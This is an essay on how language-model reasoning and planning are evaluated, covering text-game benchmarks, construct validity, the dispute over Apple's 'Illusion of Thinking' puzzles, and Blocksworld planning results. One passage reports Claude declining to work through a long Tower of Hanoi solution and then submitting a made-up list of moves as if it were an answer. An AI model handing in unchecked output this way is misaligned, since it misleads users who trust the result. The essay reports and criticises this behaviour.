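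All of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Text games still count toward broader rankings. The Center for AI Safety, where TextQuests originated, includes text adventures among the five tests in its index of text capabilities, according to its newsletter *AISN 66*. Newer results have come from smaller tests, including a private game that Claude Opus 5 completed in August 2026.

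### Telling the explanations apart

The hints help separate working out a solution from carrying it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini score about the same without hints, but Gemini gains 37 points with them and Grok gains 10. Apparently, Gemini's main difficulty was working out what to do, while Grok struggled to act on even a strong clue. The hint booklets are long, so difficulty with long documents may explain part of Grok's result.

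Even with hints, models often fail because of memory errors. In the game *Wishbringer*, most models that had climbed a cliff failed to get back down, even though they only had to reverse the directions in their own record. Phan and colleagues also saw models incorrectly report, late in a game, that they had already picked up an object.

A run without hints does not rule out recall, because the model may have read the solution during training. Cui and colleagues strongly suspect this happened with *Zork I*, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept mentioning *Zork* in its reasoning. Yet no model earned more than half the available points. Nearly all the models they studied closely could follow a list of commands in Simon Says, so they would probably have done well if they could have recited a walkthrough. Whatever they remembered of *Zork* was too patchy to use. A low score on a game with published solutions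 is stronger evidence against a model's ability than the same score on a new game.

Another way to test for recall is to rename things. A researcher could turn *Zork*'s dam into a canal lock and its wrench into a pair of pliers while leaving the puzzle unchanged. A model that was reciting a walkthrough should then do worse, while one that was solving the puzzle should do about as well as before. The choice of names matters because calling the wrench a "blicket" would also prevent the model from using its ordinary knowledge of what wrenches are for, which a player can fairly use. A drop in score could then come from losing either the memorized solution or that ordinary knowledge. Testing the model with both familiar and made-up names would help to separate these causes.

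*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea outside games. The researchers described the rules of made-up languages to models in ordinary English, without examples, and chose rules that clashed with the patterns of normal text. A model that could only repeat familiar patterns should fail. They collected 50 answers for each rule from each of five models, two of which were the same model with reasoning on and off, and at least one model clearly followed each rule. They conclude that superficial patterns cannot fully explain what the models do, and they explicitly do not claim human-like understanding. That seems about right. Success on a task like this is informative because repeating familiar patterns leads to the wrong answer, but failure is much less informative because the tasks are hard.

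The most direct check is to test models on a new game. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (June 2026), James describes testing them on a ten-room dungeon he built himself. In its hardest puzzle, a crank rotates a distant room, so the player has to act in one place and look for the effect in another. Recent models still failed, even though James's harness made them keep a map, write down hypotheses and predict what each action would reveal. Some got through the rotating room by luck without understanding it, and a score based on rooms reached would have counted that as success.

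In August Claude Opus 5 finished the dungeon, as James reports in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. It took 76 turns, while a perfect player would need 48. The model first guessed that the crank moved the entrance hall, then that the crank opened a lock. It checked both ideas and noticed on the way back that a passage had opened. It also had three wrong ideas about how to use a magnifying glass. James found these mistakes reassuring, because a model that knew the solution would not have made them.

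This is good evidence against recall, though James had been writing publicly about the game since April, so a newer model could have read about it. It is weaker evidence about what Opus 5 could do alone, because James had spent four months improving the harness on this one dungeon and made further changes the night before the win. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but never finished. Running Fable 5 again in the final harness would have shown how much of the improvement came from the new model.

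New games can also show whether a player learns. In the repeated-play test that Ou wrote about, Epoch AI gives models the rulebook and a card database for *Earthborne Rangers*, so they don't need to know the game beforehand. In the first results, which came before the gains Ou reported, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games. All three stayed far below an expert's score of 20 points out of 21.

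### What Bean and colleagues found in 445 benchmarks

Checks like these are fairly rare. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered 21 questions about each. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

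About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Reasoning, for example, has no agreed definition, so using a contested one isn't a mistake in itself. But two benchmarks described as measuring reasoning can measure quite different things.

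Many benchmarks also reused material, with 42.6% taking items from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drawing on human exams or other existing material. Elsewhere in the paper, Bean and colleagues give 38.2% as the figure for both kinds of reuse together, which cannot be right if 42.6% is correct for the first kind alone. Reused items are more likely to have appeared in a model's training data, and the new benchmark has the same gaps as the material it reuses. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder ones.

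Only 16.0% of the papers used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers of the rest had to guess whether a difference was larger than chance would produce. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers. A test described without such evidence may still be good, but readers can't tell from the paper. Bean and colleagues end with a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

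Their search stopped at 2024, so it missed both text-game suites from 2025, which have some of the same weaknesses. Both reuse existing games. TALES runs each game five times and reports the spread, but TextQuests runs each model only once per setting, and GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.1 by just two points in the run with hints. A single mistake can decide a comparison that close. In Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, a Claude Opus model playing *9:05*, a short game about an office worker's morning, drove back for a wallet it was already carrying and lost to the cheaper Sonnet. The blogger had run each game once because an Opus session cost about $4. Scores also depend on which games are chosen. GPT-4o mini's ranged from 13% to 40% across four games.

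### Freiesleben on what an ability word means

Even a suite with fresh games and careful statistics would not settle what it means to say a language model can plan. Freiesleben compares three answers from the philosophy of psychology and prefers the oldest, the nomological account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. He takes the idea of a network of relations from this account.

The theory of human abilities that Freiesleben uses as his example puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. Planning several steps ahead is one of the narrow tasks that make up reasoning. On this theory, a suite of text adventures that tested planning perfectly would still cover only part of reasoning, a fault that psychologists call construct underrepresentation. Freiesleben recommends drawing up the network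 before building the test. For a text game, one might predict that scores will correlate most closely with scores on other planning problems, somewhat less with scores on syllogisms, and hardly at all with knowledge of 1980s computer games.

Under Denny Borsboom's stricter causal account, from 2004, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For *Zork* to measure planning, something inside the model would have to do the planning, and models with more of this ability would have to get further in the game because of it. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding to apply to language models at present. Researchers have found parts of models that perform addition or represent the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for an ability as broad as reasoning. A strict follower of Borsboom could reply that we should then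 stop saying that benchmarks measure abilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because ability words help people describe and predict what models do whether or not a matching mechanism exists.

Under the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, such as choosing a model to run a help desk because it did well at text adventures. This avoids the question of whether the ability exists. Freiesleben objects that validity then covers almost everything, including the ethics of using the test, and that the account gives little guidance on what the ability is. He notes that Kane also thought abstract abilities usually need a network behind them. Some writers treat the three accounts as complementary, using the network for theory and the inferential account for practical use.

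A serious objection from Borsboom is that a word's place in a network may give it a meaning without ensuring that it refers to anything real, and that few words in psychology have a place so specific that only one thing could fill it. Freiesleben answers that psychologists have had to use sparse networks because people will not take hundreds of tests, whereas a language model can.

That is a fair answer about the amount of data, but it doesn't address a problem specific to language models. Larger models tend to plan better, remember more and know more walkthroughs, so many of the correlations that a theory of planning predicts could appear even if the games mainly tested recall. Borsboom's demand for causes is more useful here than Freiesleben allows. A researcher can change the names in a game, remove the hints and see which change lowers the score, all without finding a planning mechanism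 inside the model.

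## Checking the puzzles, the scoring and the answer limits

A puzzle can test the right ability and still give an invalid score if it has no solution, if the marking program counts a refusal as a mistake, or if the correct answer is longer than the model's output limit. All of these problems came up in a dispute that began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the reasoning models of the day failed completely on certain puzzles above a certain size. Many people took the paper, which came from a team at Apple, as proof that language models cannot reason.

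### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the questions in training. They also wanted to raise the difficulty one step at a time without changing the rules, so they chose four puzzles that can be made any size.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
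| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs in a two-seat boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to N |

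The main experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning version, DeepSeek-V3. The accuracy tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, where a token is a unit of text, often part of a word. The team collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked each answer move by move, marking it wrong if any move was illegal.

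On small puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored about zero on large ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18% of its eight-disk towers and almost none with nine disks. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues also tried putting a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. The models did no better, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same size.

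### What people concluded

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles and concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" and that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers. They made this general claim even though they acknowledged that their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning.

Others went further. Milmo (2025), in *Advanced AI suffers 'accuracy collapse' with complex problems*, reported in the *Guardian* that Apple's researchers had found "fundamental limitations" in the most advanced models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* (2025) quotes a social media post, with 12 million views, saying that these models do not reason at all and only memorise patterns. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called it embarrassing that language models could not reliably solve the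 Tower of Hanoi, and thought their chances of reaching AGI seemed remote. Marcus also quoted Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, who said the models' reasoning did not look logical or intelligent because they could not follow an algorithm even when given it. Mirzadeh said the team was not arguing that people have no limits.

Some commentators blamed journalists for the exaggeration, but Mowshowitz blamed the paper's abstract. This seems fair, because the abstract itself generalizes from puzzles to "reasoning capabilities".

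### Six pairs in a three-seat boat

The clearest error was in River Crossing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a boat with four or more seats can get any number of pairs across, but a smaller boat with k seats can get at most 2k − 1 pairs across. The limit for a three-seat boat is therefore five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so their puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution.

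The simulator accepted only a list of moves that got everyone across. These puzzles have no solution, so every answer failed, including a correct statement that they can't be solved. Any solver would score zero regardless of ability, so the likelihood ratio for that score is 1.

In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained that the larger puzzles need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the problem. This in effect concedes that the puzzles were impossible. But they also replied, reasonably, that accuracy had already mostly collapsed at three pairs. That puzzle takes only 11 crossings, and Claude typically made its first illegal move at about the fourth. With six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, there are at most 2^7 = 128 arrangements, and the rules forbid many of them. A solver could work through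 them all in far fewer than 64,000 tokens.

Some evidence suggests that memory affects the results. In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), the AI researcher Lawrence Chan found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle under its more common names, "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". Sometimes a model gave the right answer even though its written reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that it remembered the solution. Chan is otherwise very critical of the Apple paper, but he calls this the best case for its view.

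Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable crossings only, with ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs in a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The solution is long but simple, because two complete pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, so that no actor is ever without an agent. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs, which Shojaee and colleagues had used to measure difficulty, was therefore a poor measure of it. The model had little trouble with two-seat boats, but a commenter on Mowshowitz's post reported that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 failed the three-pair version in a couple of attempts each.

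Blocks World had a smaller mismatch between the instructions and the marking. Lawsen (2025) says in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. Finding a short solution is fairly easy, but finding the shortest can be extremely hard, so a model that followed its instructions may have wasted effort. The prompt printed in the revised Apple paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

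### Whether the answer fits

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution. Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move. At that rate, a list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a list for 13 disks takes about 82,000. The original Apple paper included towers of more than 12 disks, which the models could not solve because the full list of moves would exceed the limit. The revised version leaves these towers out.

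This objection is correct for the tallest towers, but it does not explain the collapse at around seven to nine disks. A list of moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance, and the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Reasoning also uses tokens, but *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that in a re-run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, even a limit of 30,000 tokens never cut an answer short.

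A better version of the objection is that the models stopped working through the moves before they reached the token limit. When Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a full solution would take too many tokens. It then gave the correct algorithm and an incorrect list of moves that it had not worked through. Another person who repeated the test, quoted by Mowshowitz, saw Claude stop reasoning through the moves when the tower had more than about seven disks. This would explain why the reasoning became shorter as the towers grew, which Shojaee and colleagues had called counterintuitive. Chan considers stopping early good judgement on the models' part.

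Declining to write out a thousand moves by hand was partly good judgement, since that is a silly way to solve the puzzle, and a refusal is poor evidence of inability. But a model that explains why it will not do the work and then hands in a made-up list has still given a wrong answer, and a user who trusted the list would be worse off than one who got a plain refusal. Answer length also can't explain the failures on River Crossing with three pairs or Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, because those answers are short enough to write out in full.

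Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether answer length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. The model still struggled from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer cannot have been the only problem. However, a full solution still needed just as many correct moves, and a model that starts halfway through has to work out where it is in the procedure. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They mostly made legal moves but often went back and forth without finishing.

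### Asking for a program

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer, asking several models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy and answers of under 5,000 tokens, but gave no exact scores and acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

The result shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could have carried it out. The 15 disks make it sound more impressive than it is, because a program for 15 disks is the same as one for three with a different number in it, so writing it is no harder for a taller tower. Such programs are also standard textbook examples, as Shojaee and colleagues point out in their reply. They compare the request for a program to a student asking to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

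Chan answers that people solve problems in this way too. He would write a script if faced with 1,023 moves, and he thinks that recognising when a script is better is a more important kind of intelligence than executing the moves without error. Marcus concedes that many people would fail with eight disks, but replies that we built computers to make up for such failings, so an AGI should not share them. Much of this disagreement is about what AGI should mean. The two results are compatible, since a model can know a procedure and still make mistakes when it carries out the steps itself.

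This could also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help, since a model that can already write the program learns nothing from being shown it. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection by pointing to Checker Jumping, a puzzle whose solution is less well known, where supplying an algorithm did not help either. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. It does not indicate which move is right, so following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution itself. *LEAD* (2026) describes a fairer test, in which the prompt contains the best strategy for each puzzle and the model writes down the position after every move. A researcher can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the board.

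### The rebuttal that began as a joke

Lawsen's paper did much to spread these objections. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) identifies him as a staff member of the funder Open Philanthropy and his co-author, "C. Opus", as Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The second version of Lawsen's paper credits Claude with most of the writing but no longer lists it as an author.

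The first version's argument about length had a serious error because it assumed that a model would rewrite the complete list of moves at every step of its reasoning. Token use would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a 64,000-token limit would stop a model at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy fell. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the second version, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and acknowledges that the collapse comes well before it. He kept the conclusion but now argues that models choose to stop early. He also corrected a mismatch between the stated 5 tokens per move and his formulas, which used 10. Chan found further mistakes in claims about how hard the puzzles are for computers in general.

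Lawsen later explained that the paper was a joke. According to The Decoder, he called going viral "kind of scary". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus took Lawsen's admission as a further reason to think the Apple result still stood. Some readers missed the news for months. Shin (2025), who ran a machine learning journal club, had presented the paper as genuine research by Anthropic and published a correction in November.

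The joke is a good reason not to cite Lawsen's paper as an authority, but it doesn't affect whether six pairs can cross in a three-seat boat. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, noted at the time that the joke described real problems with Apple's study. Readers can check Lawsen's better arguments without relying on him, and Chan made several of them seriously.

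### How small errors add up

One wrong move fails the whole answer, so long solutions require extreme accuracy. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect run of m moves is p^m. Ten disks need 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect run is 0.999^1023, or about 36%, and at 99.99% it is about 90%.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect run at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
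|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.001% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves would almost certainly fail all 25 attempts at ten disks. A graph of its accuracy would seem to show a collapse somewhere between five and ten disks, even though its error rate per move stayed the same. A fall to zero is therefore poor evidence that an ability is missing, since it could just as well come from an ability that is slightly unreliable.

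Small models show the same gap between steps and whole solutions. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes models trained on towers of up to eight disks and tested on towers of 12. At least 99.75% of their tokens were correct, but the share of complete solutions they got right differed between training runs that varied only in their random starting point.

The simple formula doesn't fit the Apple results very well, though. Marcus puts Claude's accuracy at under 80% with seven disks and at almost nothing with eight. If the figure for seven disks were 80%, Claude would have been right on about 99.8% of moves, and the formula would predict about 64% for eight disks. Claude's first error also came earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100). If the error rate per move were constant, the first error would tend to come at about the same point whatever the tower's height.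 The error rate therefore seems to have risen as the towers grew, and one likely cause is the habit that Chan and others observed, in which Claude stopped working through the moves and just wrote out a list.

Mistakes may also be related to each other. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits language models badly on long, repetitive tasks. In their account, small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up over the length of the task, and the model makes a mistake when the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy can be written as

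accuracy = P(χ²_q < q ÷ (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task, r is the rate of noise per token, q is roughly the number of ways the model could plausibly go wrong, and χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks, then drops quickly as tasks get longer. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)). If length is measured in moves, a model that solved 80% of seven-disk towers would solve about 33% of eight-disk towers, compared with 64% under the simple formula.

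Raju and Netrapalli tested this on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fit very well in several cases but failed completely on one task. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one kind of compounding error. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When the team removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, the model still collapsed, and slightly earlier, so random choice was not the main cause. But the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise in the model's own calculations, and removing the randomness would not prevent them.

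Compounding errors explain very little of the failure on the short puzzles. A model that gets 99% of moves right should solve an 11-move crossing about 90% of the time and a 24-move checkers puzzle about 79% of the time. Models that almost always fail these puzzles probably have trouble searching for a solution when they don't already know a procedure. These failures are the strongest evidence in the Apple paper, though they got much less attention than the Tower of Hanoi results. They support the claim that several reasoning models of early 2025 were bad at certain small search problems, but they are far from sufficient to show that the models could not reason.

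The long puzzles show a real weakness, because reliability is useful in its own right. A system that makes one error in a thousand steps is excellent at answering single questions but unfit for a job of 10,000 steps unless something catches its mistakes.

### Later models

Newer models have done better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size on its own, and 91% with a planning method built around it. The paper presents this as contradicting the claim that language models cannot get past six disks. But an average over many sizes doesn't show where the failures begin, and including more easy problems would have raised it.

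In April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* extended the approach to nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. It tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, both of which have since had successors, and still found limits that depend on the size of the problem.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making over a million moves without a mistake. By the simple formula, a model working alone would need to make fewer than one error in about 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of doing this. The result shows that a surrounding system could prevent or correct the errors behind the "collapse", but it does not show that any model is that accurate on its own.

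## Judging claims that models cannot do something

A person who says that language models cannot plan may mean that they sometimes get planning problems wrong, that they usually do, or that no model of this kind could ever plan properly. A failed test is some evidence for all three claims, but it can prove only the first.

One checked example is enough to show that a system can fail, provided that the problem had a solution and the scoring was correct. This finding is modest, but it refutes any claim that the system never makes such mistakes.

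A claim that failures are frequent needs a failure rate to support it. The tester has to say which problems the rate covers, choose a sample of them without regard to how the model does on each, and report the successes along with the failures. The rate applies only to the model tested, and perhaps only to problems of the size tested.

A claim that a kind of model cannot do something in principle needs an argument about how such models work, because no number of failures shows that the next model will fail too. Some such arguments are sound. For example, Deep Blue could not have played draughts, and a model that can write at most 64,000 tokens cannot write out an answer twice that long. Anyone making such a claim should also define the kind of model in advance, because one clear success by a model of that kind would refute the claim.

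People have made all three claims about planning, and researchers have tested language models on the same family of planning problems since 2022.

### A planning problem with three blocks

A classical planning problem has a start state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. The preconditions for picking up a block are that the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. The effects are that the hand is holding the block and the block is no longer on the table.

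Suppose the yellow block sits on the red block, and the blue block stands beside them. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack the yellow block from the red block.
2. Put the yellow block down on the table.
3. Pick up the blue block.
4. Stack the blue block on the yellow block.
5. Pick up the red block.
6. Stack the red block on the blue block.

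After step 2 the red block is free, but the blue block should go onto the yellow one before the red block goes onto the blue. Planning means noticing this before moving anything. Putting the red block on the blue one first would achieve half of the goal, but the red block would have to come off again before the blue one could move onto the yellow.

Classical planners are programs that solve such problems by search. They take a problem written in a formal language called PDDL and try sequences of actions, using rules of thumb to decide which to try first. The same planner can plan lift movements or parcel deliveries if someone writes down the actions.

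### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Early claims that language models could plan rested mostly on everyday tasks, which a model might do by remembering how people usually do them. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark meant to separate planning from remembering. Its best-known part is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans run from 2 to 16 steps. The prompt explains the rules in English, and a program checks the model's plan. Any valid plan passes in this part of the benchmark, even if it has unnecessary steps. In a sample answer in the paper, GPT-4 passed with a six-step plan where four steps would have been enough.

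PlanBench also includes disguised problems, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of objects, actions and relations. In the version known as Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" might become "attack". The prompt still explains when one may "attack" and what happens afterwards, so the problem has the same solutions. A classical planner does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

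A language model may do much worse on the disguised version. As with a renamed text game, the disguise may stop it from using either its memory of similar puzzles or ordinary knowledge that it could fairly use. People would probably also slow down if they had to "attack" blocks. A moderate drop is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot plan, but a drop to nearly zero is harder to explain this way.

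### From GPT-3 to o1

InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of the 600 ordinary problems, and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that by September 2024 the best plain language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6%, but no plain model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. They also gave GPT-4 a translation of the disguised words back into the ordinary ones, which raised its score only to 10%. A model that could both plan with blocks and use a glossary should have come close to 34%, so this result is better evidence of a real weakness than the low Mystery scores alone.

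OpenAI then released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and the same researchers tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. In case o1's training data included the Mystery wording, they disguised the problems with random strings instead, and the score fell to 37.3%. This drop is hard to interpret because they also switched the prompt from English to formal PDDL.

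They then gave o1-preview 110 larger problems without any disguise, each with 6 to 20 blocks and needing at least 20 steps. The model solved only 23.6% of them. Someone could accurately report that o1 solved 98% of Blocksworld problems or that it failed three quarters of them, depending on which problems were counted, so a claim about how often a model fails at planning means little without the size of the problems.

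### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems. It was first posted in November 2025 and later revised to include newer models. The test set had 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks. Each model got one attempt per task, without tools, and a program checked every plan. The models were compared with LAMA, a classical planner that researchers often use as a baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

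| System | Ordinary tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved one more ordinary task than LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more than the best planner. That lead of 11 is small given that each model had a single attempt, and it depends on the mix of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners in four domains and lost to the best of them in the other four. It solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, against 31 for the best planner, but only 16 of the tasks about directing planetary rovers, against 34. It is fair to say that the models did about as well as classical planners on these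 eight domains, but it would be a stretch to say they did better.

When Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, they found that it regularly recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. It might then have used strategies it remembered. This seems to have made little difference, because with the disguise the model solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised and also seven fewer in the four it never recognised.

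### Newer results on why models fail

Some of the newest research is about why models fail. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, October 2026) renamed more and more of the relations in Blocksworld without changing the problems themselves. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every relation renamed. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans were garbled or contained actions whose preconditions did not hold. Because nothing else about the problems changed, the words must have caused the drop. When the wording was completely disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only about 6% of the tasks it had previously solved, so models seem to vary a lot in how much they depend on familiar words.

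The introduction to the same paper cites a finding that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems, and presents it as current. Corrêa and colleagues had reported far higher scores eleven months earlier. Bowman complained about this habit in 2021.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether planning is one ability at all. They gave 1,040 questions of eight kinds to 11 open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some questions asked which actions are possible in a given state or what an action would change. Others asked whether a goal can be reached at all, or which facts must become true on the way to it. A statistical model with two separate abilities fitted the answers better than a model with one:

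P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's strengths in the two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a right answer is 18%, and perfecting the first ability would raise it only to 20%.

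Models got better at following individual steps as they got larger and reasoned for longer, but their ability to survey what is reachable hardly changed. A score that stays flat as models grow is better evidence of a lasting limit than a single low score, because it suggests that making models larger will not help. But Huang and colleagues only tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, and some of the largest models can find valid plans hundreds of steps long.

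They also found signs that a model may fail to use information it has. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own verdicts were right 50% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, which was trained on this task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every wrong answer shows a missing ability.

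### Kambhampati's argument

The best-known case that language models cannot plan comes from Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose group built PlanBench. It is a claim about what such models can do in principle, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A plain language model answers by "approximate retrieval", which means producing something close to what it saw in training.
2. Planning requires working out the consequences of actions, and retrieval cannot do this reliably when the problem is unfamiliar.
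3. So plain language models cannot plan in any general way, and their successes come from familiar examples.

The argument was useful because it could be tested. If it was right, scores should fall sharply when the problems were disguised to hide the familiar examples, and until September 2024 they did.

When o1 solved half of the Mystery problems, Kambhampati and his co-authors called it an "approximate reasoner" and put it in a new category, large reasoning models. They guessed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach it which reasoning steps are useful. It seems too harsh to call this rescuing the theory by renaming the counterexample, because they revised their view within a week and the distinction has held up fairly well. For example, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 20 of the 360 tasks of Corrêa and colleagues and none of the disguised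 ones.

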